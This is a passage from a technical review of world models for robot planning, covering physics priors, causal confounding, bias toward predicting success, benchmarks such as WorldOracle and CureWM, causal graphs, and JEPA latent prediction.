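A kitchen is harder than a spring because almost everything in it loses energy. Cui and Ma therefore add terms for energy loss and for the robot's actions. In the spring example, with drag c and an outside push u, the second equation becomes

dp/dt = −kq − cp/m + u,

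and the energy now falls by c(p/m)² per second and rises by u times the velocity. This works well for smooth drag, such as air resistance. Friction between solid surfaces is less convenient. It reverses direction when the movement does, and it can hold a mug still against any push up to a limit that depends on how hard the surfaces press together.

Contact is harder to model because when a mug lands on a counter, its momentum drops to almost zero within milliseconds, so the model has to predict exactly when and where the surfaces meet. Soft objects such as tea towels also take many more coordinates to describe. Cui and Ma acknowledge these difficulties and add another learned term for whatever the equations miss. The more the predictions depend on that term, the less the built-in structure guarantees. That fits the small gain Chen, Zhan and colleagues found on simulated household tasks.

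Other kinds of built-in structure can help without specifying the equations. *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) presents 3DGSim, which learns how objects move from video but represents them in 3D. When the researchers removed the ground, which never happened in training, 3DGSim's rollouts remained physically consistent, while a version of Cosmos fine-tuned for comparison often left the objects hanging in the air. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the researchers could delete the ground from 3DGSim's scene but had to edit it out of an image for Cosmos.

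A physics engine, the software that computes motion and collisions in games and engineering, can make all the predictions while a generator draws the result. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) describes one step toward this, PIN-WM, which puts the equations for rigid objects inside the model. Training then looks for the values of mass, friction and similar quantities that make the equations match the observed motion. Once the model has learned the friction of a dry mug, a developer can lower that value to simulate a wet mug without recording one. *MPMWorlds* (2026) goes further and trains a vision-language model to write a simulation program for a scene, with 15 candidate programs per test.

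A physics engine's accuracy depends on the shapes and materials it is given, and reconstructing those from camera images is a separate problem. Its rules for contact are also approximations. Most current generators would be hard to pair with an engine because users can't inspect their assumptions about the scene. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models as simulators, found that only 6 of 163 systems let a user look up objects' states or physical parameters while the model runs.

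### Scale and approximate physics

Some researchers expect larger models and more video to make these additions unnecessary. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) says current generators show "impressive implicit learning of physical principles", citing a basketball in a Veo 3 video that bounces downstairs and deforms on impact. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents video as a natural foundation for world models because vision is the main way people and robots perceive the world.

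Kang and colleagues' own results partly support this view. For new combinations of familiar things, a larger and more varied training set cut the share of impossible videos from 67% to 10%, and a larger model cut it from 24% to 10%. Most new situations in a kitchen are combinations of this kind. In the collision videos, the models also predicted unseen pairs of speeds well when these lay between pairs in the training set, but badly when they lay outside that range. With enough video, more of the situations a robot meets will fall within the range of its training data. But scale did not improve predictions outside the range, and no amount of video can show the weight of a closed carton.

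But a robot may not need exact laws. If it pours coffee into a mug, the model can get every splash wrong as long as the coffee ends up in the mug. People can also choose plans that leave room for error. If a sturdy mug needs between 3 and 12 newtons of grip, depending on whether it is full or wet, the robot can use 15 and ignore the difference. A model without the underlying law can even be more accurate than one with it, as the ellipse-fitting planetary model is when nothing disturbs the orbit.

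This argument is weaker for a planner than for a model that only predicts familiar events. A planner compares many unusual actions, and matching the nearest training case goes wrong for those. Some tasks also leave no room for error. A full paper cup might slip if gripped with less than 3 newtons when dry or less than 6 when wet, but collapse at 5. The robot can carry the cup safely only when it is dry, so it has to detect whether the cup is wet.

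## Does the model predict what an action would cause?

Planning requires predicting what would happen if the robot took an action. Recordings show what happened when a person or another robot chose that action for a particular reason. If the model can't detect that reason and it also affects the outcome, the model may learn the wrong effect.

For example, drivers brake hard when a crash is near. Suppose a dashboard camera records 10,000 moments of driving. In 100 of them, a car is about to pull out of a side road, visible to the driver through the side window but outside the camera's view. With this hazard, braking hard cuts the chance of a crash from 80% to 20%. Without the hazard, nobody crashes.

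| | Moments | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, driver brakes hard | 90 | 18 |
| Hazard, driver doesn't brake hard | 10 | 8 |
| No hazard, driver brakes hard | 90 | 0 |
| No hazard, driver doesn't brake hard | 9,810 | 0 |

A model that receives only the camera image and the driver's action will learn that a crash follows hard braking 10% of the time (18 of 180) and any other action 0.08% of the time (8 of 9,820). Both figures correctly describe the recordings, but a planner that treated them as the effects of its own actions would never brake hard.

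In the standard notation, P(crash | brake) is the probability of a crash when we see that someone has braked. P(crash | do(brake)) is the probability when something sets the brakes from outside, whatever would normally have led to braking. If h stands for whether the hazard is present, then

P(crash | brake) = Σ P(crash | brake, h) × P(h | brake),

P(crash | do(brake)) = Σ P(crash | brake, h) × P(h).

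The two formulas differ only in the last factor. The hazard is present in half of the moments when someone brakes hard, but in only 1% of all moments. The second formula therefore gives a crash risk of 0.2% with hard braking and 0.8% without it, so braking cuts the risk to a quarter. A planner needs the second formula, because its own decision to brake is not evidence of a hazard.

Policies that imitate people can make a related mistake. In an example from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), a driving policy trained on images that include the dashboard learns to brake whenever the brake light is on. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) attributes this to road hazards, which cause both the braking and the light.

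Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, give conditions under which a world model's ordinary predictions are also correct for interventions. Given the state, no hidden factor may affect both the action and the outcome, and every action must sometimes occur in every state. The true transition model, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), has no hidden factors because its state includes everything that affects what happens next. A learned model uses images or a latent state instead. If these leave out a factor that affects the outcome, the model can wrongly attribute that factor's effect to the action.

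### Bias towards success

A model can also get an action's effect wrong when nothing is hidden. Suppose a robot has recorded 1,000 attempts to grasp a mug. In 950 the gripper was aligned with the handle and the grasp succeeded, and in the other 50 it was misaligned and the grasp failed. A model that ignores alignment and always predicts success is right 95% of the time. Training puts little pressure on the model to use alignment, because doing so would correct only 50 of the 1,000 predictions. But on a new set where 40% of attempts fail, the same model is right only 60% of the time.

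Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove a more extreme version in *World Models Dream of Success*. If the recordings contain only one action for each situation, a model can ignore the action and still fit the outcomes as well as any model that uses it, just by learning what usually happens in each situation. The proof doesn't show that a trained network will ignore the action.

In experiments, some networks came close to ignoring the actions they were given. Cosmos Policy is a video model that also chooses a robot's actions and estimates how likely the task is to succeed. When researchers altered recorded action sequences for a two-armed robot by freezing the arms, reversing the order of the actions or opening both grippers, the estimates changed by less than 0.01. On simulated tasks with a single arm, they ran altered sequences to see which failed. The model's average estimate was 0.601 for the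 failures and 0.603 for successful sequences from the same starting points.

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 model configurations for this bias. It changed successful action sequences in one of six ways, such as loosening the grip, releasing the object early or tilting the wrist, and used a vision-language model to judge whether the generated video showed a failure. DreamDojo, a robot world model with 2 billion parameters, scored 48.7 out of 100 for showing failures. Further training on mostly successful recordings of one robot raised its completion rate on ordinary tasks from 14% to 92%, but lowered its failure score to 23.1. A larger version with 14 billion parameters did worse, scoring 12.8 both before and after such training. Wan 2.1 had the highest failure score, at 87.2, but it completed only 58% of ordinary tasks, so it may have received credit for failures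 it did not predict from the action.

These scores also rely on the assumption that the altered actions would fail. Xu and colleagues executed the same six kinds of change in simulation, and even at the strongest setting only 158 of 336 sequences failed. Yang and colleagues' changes may have been more severe, but without executing them, nobody can tell whether a predicted success is a mistake.

### WorldOracle

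Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOracle*, compare predictions with what real robots did. The benchmark, released in October 2026, comes from AgiBot, Nvidia and three universities. The main test works like this:

1. A person operates a robot for about two minutes, making several attempts to pick up fruit, hang a towel, pour water or pull a drawer. About 40% of the attempts fail.
2. A world model receives the first camera image and the recorded actions. It generates a video of the whole episode in open loop, without any further real images.
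3. Software compares the generated video with the real one.

The benchmark has 335 episodes. People controlled AgiBot's G2 robot in 100, controlled a two-armed robot called YAM in 75, and used their own hands in 100. In the remaining 60, a learned policy controlled the G2, with more hesitation and jitter than a person.

Each of the four measures is scored from 0 to 100. *Physical outcome* uses a vision-language model to check facts at the end of each attempt, such as whether the gripper is holding the green cup. *Spatial alignment* measures how closely the arm and objects follow their real positions, and *key-area fidelity* measures how closely the image around them resembles the real video. For models that generate more than one camera view, *multi-view coherence* checks whether the arm is in the right place in all three views at once. When 119 people compared pairs of generated videos,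 they agreed with the measures 88% to 93% of the time.

Duan and colleagues tested seven models, five of them on the robots. For the G2, they first trained each model on recordings in which about 20% of the attempts failed or were clumsy. Each overall score below is the average of the first three measures.

| Model | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, whole episode | Spatial alignment, whole episode | Physical outcome, whole episode |
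|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.86 | 63.33 | 73.49 | 60.26 |
| IRASim | 49.20 | 35.04 | 37.60 | 42.06 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.59 | 30.40 | 29.44 | 38.31 |
| DreamDojo | 50.56 | 27.08 | 18.10 | 37.97 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.99 | 26.60 | 25.26 | 33.43 |

Cosmos 3 ranked second over 30 seconds but last over whole episodes. Every model got worse over time because errors accumulate in a rollout. A low score for a whole episode can therefore come from this drift as well as from a mistake about what an action causes.

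The models predict where the robot's arm goes much better than what it does to objects. When the arm and the objects were scored separately for spatial alignment over the first 30 seconds, every model scored higher for the arm. Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the objects, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. In one prediction, the arm closely followed its real path, with an alignment score of 80.8, but a drawer that the real robot had closed stayed open. GE-Sim 2.0 also scored higher for spatial alignment (73.49) than for physical outcome (60.26), but that gap alone proves little because the two scores measure different things.

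The physical-outcome scores may also make the models look better than they are. If 40% of attempts fail, a model that always showed success would get about 60% of outcomes right, which is close to GE-Sim 2.0's score. The comparison is rough because the judge checks several facts per attempt and a model can miss any of them. Still, a model can evidently get many outcomes right without following the action closely, since JointControlVideo scored 56.33 for outcomes over whole human-hand episodes but only 23.79 for spatial alignment.

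Recorded actions can also make a model look better at predicting failures than it would be during planning, because the person or policy that took them was watching the scene and could react to it. For example, a person who misses a piece of fruit usually reaches for it again. If a model receives both reaches at once, it can infer from the second that the first one failed. A planner's candidate actions contain no such clue, because the planner chooses them before seeing any results.

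### How actions enter a model

Duan and colleagues suggest that GE-Sim 2.0 follows actions well because of how it receives them. Usually, a small network turns the action, such as seven numbers for the gripper's movement, into a longer list of numbers called an *embedding*, which the video model combines with its representation of each frame. IRASim, for example, matches one embedding to each generated frame. Embeddings work for any kind of action, but the model has to learn from data which part of the image each number affects. It may learn this only for one camera position or one robot. It can also largely ignore the embedding if the image alone is usually enough to predict what comes next.

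GE-Sim 2.0 instead uses *pixel-aligned pose maps*, which draw the gripper's planned position on the image. For a camera with focal length f in pixels, a point at sideways distance X and depth Z appears at horizontal position

u = f X / Z + c,

where c is the centre of the image. If f is 600 and the gripper is 60 centimetres away, moving it two centimetres sideways shifts it by 20 pixels. The map supplies this result directly, so the model doesn't have to learn the geometry. But the calculation requires the camera's exact position, and an error in that position moves the gripper on every map. A map of positions also doesn't show how hard the gripper squeezes, which can decide whether a full mug slips.

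Both methods can leak the outcome to the model if the recording contains the robot's actual movements instead of the commands it received. Suppose the command is to close the gripper completely. If a mug is in the way, the fingers stop eight centimetres apart, and if they miss it, they close to zero. A model given the final width can use it to determine whether the grasp succeeded without predicting any contact, but only the command is available during planning.

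Most internet video has no record of actions. Developers can infer *latent actions* from such video by training two networks together. One compares consecutive frames and produces a short code, and the other reconstructs the second frame from the first frame and the code. Because the code is short, it should contain mainly what changed. A smaller set of robot recordings is then used to train the system to match codes to real commands. DreamDojo uses a method like this to transfer what it learns from videos of people to robots.

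The main risk is that the code describes every change, whatever caused it. If a person walks past while a hand reaches for a mug, the code may include the person's movement. It may also include the result of the action, so that one code means "the hand closes and the mug rises" and another means "the hand closes and the mug stays". The model would then predict outcomes well on video, because the code comes from frames that already show the outcome. But a robot can only command its gripper to close, so the system has to guess which of the two codes applies. A shorter code has less room for such information, but also for fine finger movements.

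WorldOracle's results don't show which method is best. Duan and colleagues caution that the models also differ in training data, architecture, memory and the robots they were first trained on, so the pose maps may not explain GE-Sim 2.0's lead. In particular, GE-Sim 2.0 was first trained on data from AgiBot's G1, which resembles the G2. On YAM, it led Cosmos 3 by only 65.80 to 59.16 over the first 30 seconds. Over whole YAM episodes, it scored much higher on spatial alignment (59.78 vs. 34.61) but lower on physical outcomes (49.37 vs. 62.85). A fair test would train the same model several times and change only how it receives the actions. *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) adds two components that could make outcomes easier to check. One estimates the robot's joint positions from the generated video, and the other assesses whether the task succeeded.

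### Exploratory actions

Choosing actions at random is the most reliable way to separate an action's effect from the reasons for taking it. If a coin toss had decided whether to brake hard in each of the 10,000 moments, the hazard would have been equally common with and without hard braking. About 10 crashes would have followed the 5,000 hard brakings and about 40 the other 5,000 moments, giving the correct risks of 0.2% and 0.8%. Random choice also ensures that every action sometimes occurs in every situation, as Kori and Russo require.

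But this experiment would cause about 50 crashes, while the original drivers had 26. Random actions are safer for a robot arm in an empty workspace, but most are uninformative because the arm will seldom touch a mug, let alone lift one. Another option is to record what the driver knew. With a second camera pointing out of the side window, the model could learn the effect of braking from ordinary driving, as long as drivers sometimes fail to brake for a hazard.

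### Failed attempts and counterfactual pairs

A more efficient approach is to start from actions that work and change them slightly. Xu and colleagues do this with a method called CureWM:

1. Take a successful demonstration and divide it into phases, such as approaching, grasping and carrying.
2. Change the actions from some point onward, for example by loosening the grip, and make several versions of increasing severity. Everything before that point stays the same.
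3. Execute every version, in simulation or on a real robot, and record whether it succeeds.
4. Continue training the world model on its original data plus all of these results, both successes and failures.

The original and altered sequences form *counterfactual pairs*, which share a starting point but can differ in outcome. For these pairs, a model can no longer fit the data while ignoring the action. If it gives both members of a pair the same probability of success, it can do no better than 50%. With the usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes, this costs at least

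2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39

per pair, while a model that tells the two actions apart can bring the loss close to zero.

The researchers applied CureWM to Cosmos Policy, using altered sequences from Goal, one of four sets of simulated tasks. They compared it with the same model trained for equally long on ordinary data. In the table, the model counts as predicting success if it gives a value above 0.5. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, so 50% is no better than guessing. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training, then for CureWM.

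| Task set | Failures predicted as successes | Successes predicted as failures | Success ranked above failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 80%, 30% | 31%, 38% | 50%, 74% |
| Spatial | 64%, 48% | 36%, 35% | 52%, 63% |
| Object | 54%, 37% | 57%, 59% | 47%, 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | 3%, 3% | 99%, 99% | 48%, 49% |

CureWM helped most on Goal, though the model still predicted success for 30% to 43% of failures there, depending on the training run. It also helped somewhat on two task sets that contributed no altered sequences. On LIBERO-10, the model almost never mistook a failure for a success, but only because it predicted failure nearly every time, so a low rate of false successes doesn't by itself show that a model understands failure.

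Adding a policy's own failures to the training data is less effective than adding counterfactual ones. Xu and colleagues let the policy attempt the Goal tasks 8,000 times, then compared adding 140 of its failures with adding 140 counterfactual failures in otherwise matched training. The model gave successes a value only 0.014 higher than failures when trained with the policy's own failures, compared with 0.124 higher when trained with the counterfactual ones. One possible reason is that a policy tends to fail in difficult situations, so a model can learn which situations are difficult without learning which actions fail. The two sets also differed in the types and timing of failures, so the experiment doesn't show why the counterfactual ones worked better.

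Each altered sequence also needs the correct outcome label. When the researchers labelled every altered sequence as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded, the model predicted worse outcomes for good actions too. Its gap was 0.103, compared with 0.282 for the standard method with the same amount of training.

CureWM also worked on a real robot arm that picked up and placed a cup, with Ctrl-World as the world model. After extra training on successful demonstrations alone, 27 of 30 predictions for failing sequences looked more like the recorded success than the recorded failure. After equally long training with CureWM, 10 of the 30 did. People also judged videos for 15 of the failing sequences without knowing which model had made each video. They found 8 successes in videos from the model before either kind of extra training, and none in those from the CureWM version. The test covered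 only ten demonstrations, and the improvement did not carry over to picking up a cube.

Better predictions of failure did not make the robot more successful. Cosmos Policy uses one network for both predicting and acting, so training it on failed attempts can teach it to repeat them. In a kitchen simulator, brief training on altered grasps reduced its successful drawer openings from 28 to 17 out of 30. When the researchers stopped it from learning to imitate the failed actions, it succeeded 20 times. A separate world model would let the robot learn to predict failures without also learning to imitate them.

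The pairs are also only approximately counterfactual. A true counterfactual keeps everything else the same, including random events and hidden conditions. If a mug slips from a loose grip, the slip is evidence that the mug is wet, and we should use that evidence when asking whether a firmer grip would have held it. A simulator can return to exactly the same state and try the firmer grip, but on a real robot the mug may have dried or moved by a millimetre before the second attempt.

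### Causal graphs

Another approach builds a record of what affects what into the model. In a *causal graph*, each object is a point, and an arrow from one object to another means that the first can affect what happens to the second. A single graph for a whole kitchen is not very useful, because almost any two objects can bump into each other at some time, so nearly every pair gets an arrow. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) therefore learns a *local* graph for each moment. The gripper has an arrow to the mug while touching it, but not while across the room.

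SPARTAN is a transformer with one token per object. Ordinary attention lets every token draw a little on every other token, which makes it hard to tell which influences matter. SPARTAN makes a yes-or-no choice for each pair:

Aᵢⱼ ~ Bernoulli(σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)).

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of numbers that the network computes from the states of objects i and j, and σ turns their product into a probability. If A comes out as 0, no information from object j reaches the prediction for object i in that layer. Information could still travel through a third object in another layer, so SPARTAN counts every path between two objects. Training minimises the number of paths while keeping the prediction error as low as that of a model with every connection. This removes any connection that doesn't improve the predictions.

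Lei and colleagues train a model on several environments whose dynamics differ, for example in friction. Each environment has an extra token, which can connect only to the objects it affects. In a new environment, they keep the rest of the model fixed and search for a token that fits a few observed sequences. A robot that encounters a wet mug would then have to relearn only how that mug slides. They report more accurate graphs than earlier methods and faster adaptation to changes.

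The method needs a state that is already divided into objects, and training recordings labelled by environment. It also can't rule out hidden causes. If an undetected draught moves both a curtain and a lampshade, the simplest accurate graph may have an arrow from the curtain to the lampshade. A planner might then try to move the lampshade by pulling the curtain.

A causal graph may also matter less than the data. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared models with and without a causal graph on matched data. When the models received the full state, both had the same error outside the training conditions. The correct graph helped when the models received only part of the state, because it limited how far errors spread.

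### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment. In the theorem, the environment is a set of variables, each with a probability that depends on its direct causes. A change can set a variable to a fixed value or shift it, regardless of the other variables, and several such changes can be mixed at random. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't retrain.

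The agent's *regret*, δ, is the difference between the best possible expected score and its own. If its regret is at most δ under every such change, its decisions determine a causal model with

|P′ − P| ≤ γ(δ),

where P is any true probability of a variable given its direct causes, P′ is the recovered one, and γ(δ) is an error limit. The limit is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The recovered model covers every variable that affects the score, even those the agent can't observe, although an imperfect agent's decisions may not reveal weak causal links.

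Like the proof of the later theorem about general agents, this one uses the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a robot must predict whether the kitchen floor will be wet, and scores a point if it is right. Someone will turn on a leaking tap with probability q, and otherwise dry the floor. If turning on the tap wets the floor with probability p, the floor will be wet with probability q × p. An ideal robot switches from "dry" to "wet" when this passes 0.5, so a switch at q = 0.625 means that p is 0.8. This is the probability that the floor gets wet if someone turns on the tap, not just how often a wet floor and a running tap occur together.

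The theorem assumes that each variable has finitely many values, that the variables include all common causes, and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. It holds for almost all environments, with exceptions in rare cases where effects cancel exactly. The most restrictive assumption is that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. This fits a forecast or a diagnosis, but it excludes nearly everything a robot does. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment.

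None of this shows that any particular video model is causal. The theorem assumes an agent that makes good decisions under a very large set of changes, and a video generator may make no decisions at all. Predicting recordings accurately also doesn't show that a model can act well when the environment changes. Cosmos Policy does make decisions, but its estimates of success hardly changed when the researchers reversed the actions, so there is little reason to think it meets the theorem's conditions.

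Richens and Everitt also point out that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data don't determine one. The dashboard recordings, for example, don't show the side road, so they are equally consistent with hard braking causing crashes and with a hidden hazard causing both the braking and the crashes. A larger model trained on more of the same recordings would estimate the 10% and the 0.08% more precisely, but it would get no closer to the 0.2% and 0.8% that a planner needs.

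## Should a world model predict pixels, abstract states or explicit geometry?

Suppose a robot's camera image shows a curtain blowing in the wind, which covers 10,000 pixels, and a mug the robot needs to pick up, which covers 500. If a model is trained to predict every pixel with equal weight, the curtain counts twenty times as much as the mug, even though its exact folds can't be predicted. A model that predicts an abstract summary of the image can leave out the curtain, but it may leave out the mug too. A model that stores the scene as 3D shapes can keep the mug and simplify the curtain, but it first needs to know the objects' shapes, how heavy they are and how slippery they are.

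### The arguments for each

Yann LeCun is the best-known critic of predicting pixels. He left Meta in late 2025, and his company AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to build world models, according to Silicon Sands News' *Right Once Drift Wrong*. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) sums up the case for JEPAs, which predict abstract states instead of pixels, as "pixel-perfect prediction wastes capacity". *LeWorldModel*, which LeCun co-wrote, aims to capture only the features most relevant to predicting what comes next. Those features are not always the ones a task needs. For example, a poster on the wall is easy to predict but doesn't help a robot fetch a mug. The H-JEPA researchers found that their encoder kept the background of real robot videos and dropped the arm.

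Builders of video models reply that pixels provide rich training data for every task. Any video supplies them, and people can check the result by watching it. OpenAI argued in the title of its Sora report that video generators are a path to world simulators. According to Silicon Sands News, its evidence was that Sora had learned rough 3D consistency and object permanence without being explicitly taught either. Like a JEPA, Cosmos and many other video generators work with compressed versions of images, but unlike a JEPA, they have to be able to turn those versions back into pictures.

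*PAN* (2025) builds a world model on Xing and colleagues' 2025 criticism of purely latent prediction. The model predicts abstract states but also learns to generate the matching observations. *PAN* warns that without observations in training, latent states can become meaningless or lose information that matters, and the extra loss terms used to prevent this can be fragile. It also cites a theorem by Xing and colleagues that a model which reconstructs observations well must predict latent states well, though the reverse doesn't hold.

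The theorem is a limited reply to LeCun. If a predicted image is identical to the real one, any encoder will give both the same latent state. But if a model gets every pixel right except the mug's, about 99% of the image is correct, and an encoder that tracks the mug would still show a large error. The theorem also doesn't address LeCun's objection that a model of limited size has to use much of its capacity on the curtain to reconstruct the image at all.

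World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts world models by what they produce. A *renderer*, such as Genie 3, produces images for people to look at. A *simulator* produces a state that people and programs can both compute with. A *planner* produces actions, and this category includes policies that go straight from images to actions as well as search procedures. Fei-Fei Li, who founded World Labs, argues that simulators matter most because both images and the results of actions can be derived from a good one. World Labs' own products build explicit scenes. Its *Research & Insights* page lists a newer model, Atlas, released in November 2026, which generates and reconstructs worlds.

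### JEPA training and collapse

A JEPA trains its encoder and predictor together. The basic loss is the squared distance between the predicted next latent state, ẑ, and the latent state z that the encoder computes from the real next image:

‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖².

A JEPA's encoder produces the targets the model has to predict, whereas a video model's targets are fixed images. Training can therefore lower a JEPA's loss without the model learning anything. If the networks halve every latent state, the loss falls to a quarter. If the encoder gives every image the same latent state, the loss is zero. Researchers call this failure *representation collapse*.

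Developers have several ways to prevent it. DINO-WM and the robot version of V-JEPA 2 use a pretrained encoder and keep it fixed. The V-JEPA encoders themselves learn from targets produced by a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which works in practice but has little theory behind it. PLDM, an earlier JEPA for planning, uses a seven-term loss with six weights to tune, and trying every combination of ten values for each weight would take a million training runs.

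*LeWorldModel* needs only one weight, λ, because its loss has two terms:

loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ SIGReg(Z),

SIGReg(Z) = (1/M) Σ T(Z u⁽ᵐ⁾).

As in H-JEPA, Z is a batch of latent states, each u is one of M random directions, and T measures how far the values along u depart from a bell curve, here with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the encoder collapses, all the values along any direction are the same, so they form a spike instead of a bell curve and the penalty is large. Partial collapse also raises the loss. For example, if the latent states all lie along one line, their values have too little spread in most other directions. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, if the values match the bell curve in every direction, the latent states have the intended distribution.

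The resulting model is small, with 15 million parameters. It trains on one graphics card in a few hours and describes each image with 192 numbers. LeWorldModel reports that a separate network, trained later to redraw images from these numbers, could recover most of the scene. In rollouts with a simulated arm and a cube, however, fine details such as the angle of the gripper were partly lost. This loss becomes a problem when the gripper is closing on a mug's handle, though it is harmless while the gripper is crossing the room.

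LeWorldModel did worst relative to other models on the simplest task, in which a dot moves between two rooms. Two numbers are enough to describe the dot's position, but the loss requires the latent states to spread out in a bell curve across all 192 dimensions. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) gives the same explanation and applies that requirement only within smaller sets of dimensions.

Recorded actions can also prevent collapse, because the encoder can't alter them. LeWAM trains its encoder partly to predict them. Fu and colleagues removed the bell-curve term from both LeWorldModel and LeWAM, then tried to read the block's state in Push-T from the latent states. They could recover nothing with LeWorldModel (an R² of 0.00), but with LeWAM the R² was 0.88, almost as high as with the term. Removing the term still lowered LeWAM's planning success on Push-T by 25 percentage points, so latent states that contain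 the right information can still be a poor basis for measuring distance to a goal.

### When latent states match the real variables

Klindt and colleagues asked when this kind of training recovers the variables that actually describe the world, such as the angles of a robot's joints. Their proof starts with a world whose variables z are independent of one another and follow bell curves. From one image to the next, each variable changes by

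z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is random noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values. The encoder sees only images of z. Let h(z) be the latent state that it produces. Training tries to make h(z) and h(z′) as close as possible while keeping the latent states in a bell-curve distribution.

According to the theorem, the best possible encoder has h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or a reflection. Any bending of the variables raises the loss, because bent variables are harder to predict. If ρ is 0.9, a latent number proportional to a true variable has a correlation of 0.9 from one image to the next, compared with 0.9² = 0.81 for one that depends on the variable's square and about 0.73 for one that depends on its cube.

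Rotations don't change distances, so a planner that minimises the distance to a goal would choose the same plan in the latent space as it would with the true variables. This holds if the model also correctly predicts how actions change the latent state, which the theorem doesn't cover. *DSReg* (2026) recovers each variable separately instead of a rotated mixture of them.

The second main theorem shows that, among worlds with independent variables, unchanging statistics and simple added noise, the bell curve is the only distribution that guarantees the best encoder is a rotation. A kitchen breaks both the bell-curve and independence conditions. A cupboard door is usually fully shut and sometimes fully open, so the distribution of its angle has two peaks. Once a gripper holds a mug, their positions are no longer independent.

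Klindt and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from bell curves, the true angles accounted for 95% of the variation in the latent states. When the images came from a trained policy reaching for targets, the angles never accounted for more than 50%. With the policy's data, following a straight path in the latent space also moved the real joints farther than necessary. The researchers suggest recording exploration that resembles a random walk, which supplies more suitable data than purposeful behaviour. But such recordings would leave out most of the long purposeful routes that H-JEPA's upper levels depend on.

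Outside the bell-curve world, the theorem no longer guarantees an undistorted copy of the true variables. Silicon Sands News, whose author has published a competing method, goes too far in reading the theorem as proof that more data and larger models cannot recover the truth there. Klindt and colleagues note that in the other worlds they consider, the most predictable feature still always rises or falls with a true variable, so the encoder may stretch that variable's scale without scrambling the order of its values. Planning can also work despite some distortion. *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that LeWorldModel reached 86% of its goals with a two-joint arm of this kind.

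In an experiment more relevant to the choice of what to predict, Klindt and colleagues gave the encoder fewer latent numbers than the world had variables. The encoder kept some variables almost intact and mostly lost the rest, rather than describing all of them roughly. Nobody knows yet what decides which ones it keeps. A latent state that is too small might therefore record the curtain accurately and keep almost nothing about the mug.

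### Changes of colour

If latent prediction discards irrelevant detail, repainting the background should have little effect on performance. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested this in *stable-worldmodel* by changing one thing at a time in Push-T, without retraining the models. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved.

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
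| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Size of the pusher | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Shape of the pusher | 26% | 52% | 18% |

The background was always white in training, so nothing taught the encoder to ignore its colour. A feature that never changes is also trivial to predict. The slippery floor revealed a similar problem, because friction had never varied in training either.

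DINO-WM looks less sensitive to colour, but it did badly on this test before any colour changed. The first row of the table reflects a harder test than the benchmark's main comparison, in which DINO-WM solved 92% of Push-T tasks and LeWorldModel 94%. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) gives clearer evidence in DINO-WM's favour. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, a new background colour or camera angle reduced LeWorldModel's success rate almost to the 48% that random actions achieve, while DINO-WM and a model that represents each object separately stayed close to their normal success rates. LeWorldModel still did fairly well when only the cube or the arm changed colour.

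DINO-WM's encoder was pretrained on about 142 million varied images, which probably explains its advantage. If so, the remedy for this weakness is more varied data, whatever the model predicts. Video models have the weakness too. The small ones that Kang and colleagues trained turned a blue ball into a square because every blue object in training had been square.

Camera position also matters on real robots. *V-JEPA 2* reports that several positions were tried by hand before one worked in all the experiments. The robot's base was often out of the picture, so the model had no reliable way to tell which direction a command would move the arm.

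### Planning in time

A mug that rolls off a counter 90 centimetres high reaches the floor in 0.43 seconds. A planner that takes longer than that to choose an action can't intervene before the mug lands, however accurate its world model is.

V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action and Cosmos took four minutes, even though V-JEPA 2 evaluated ten times as many candidates. It evaluated 8,000, at about 2 milliseconds each, while Cosmos evaluated 800, at about 300 milliseconds each. In the laboratory where the researchers compared them, Cosmos never managed to pick up an object and place it, while V-JEPA 2's robot model did so in 80% of attempts with a cup and 50% with a box.

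Newer latent planners are far quicker, although they work on simpler simulated tasks. *LeWorldModel* plans in under a second, up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM, mainly because it describes each image with about a two-hundredth as many tokens. Fu and colleagues report 52.5 plans a second for LeWAM and 1.62 for LeWorldModel, or 19 milliseconds per plan against 617. Fast-JEPA takes 11 milliseconds:

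1. An action network looks at the current latent state and the goal and proposes the first few actions.
2. The world model predicts where they lead, and the action network proposes the next few from there. This continues until the plan is complete.
3. The cross-entropy method tries variations on the plan. The world model predicts the final latent state of each one in a single jump from the present, without rolling through the steps in between.
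4. The robot carries out the first actions of the best plan and then replans.

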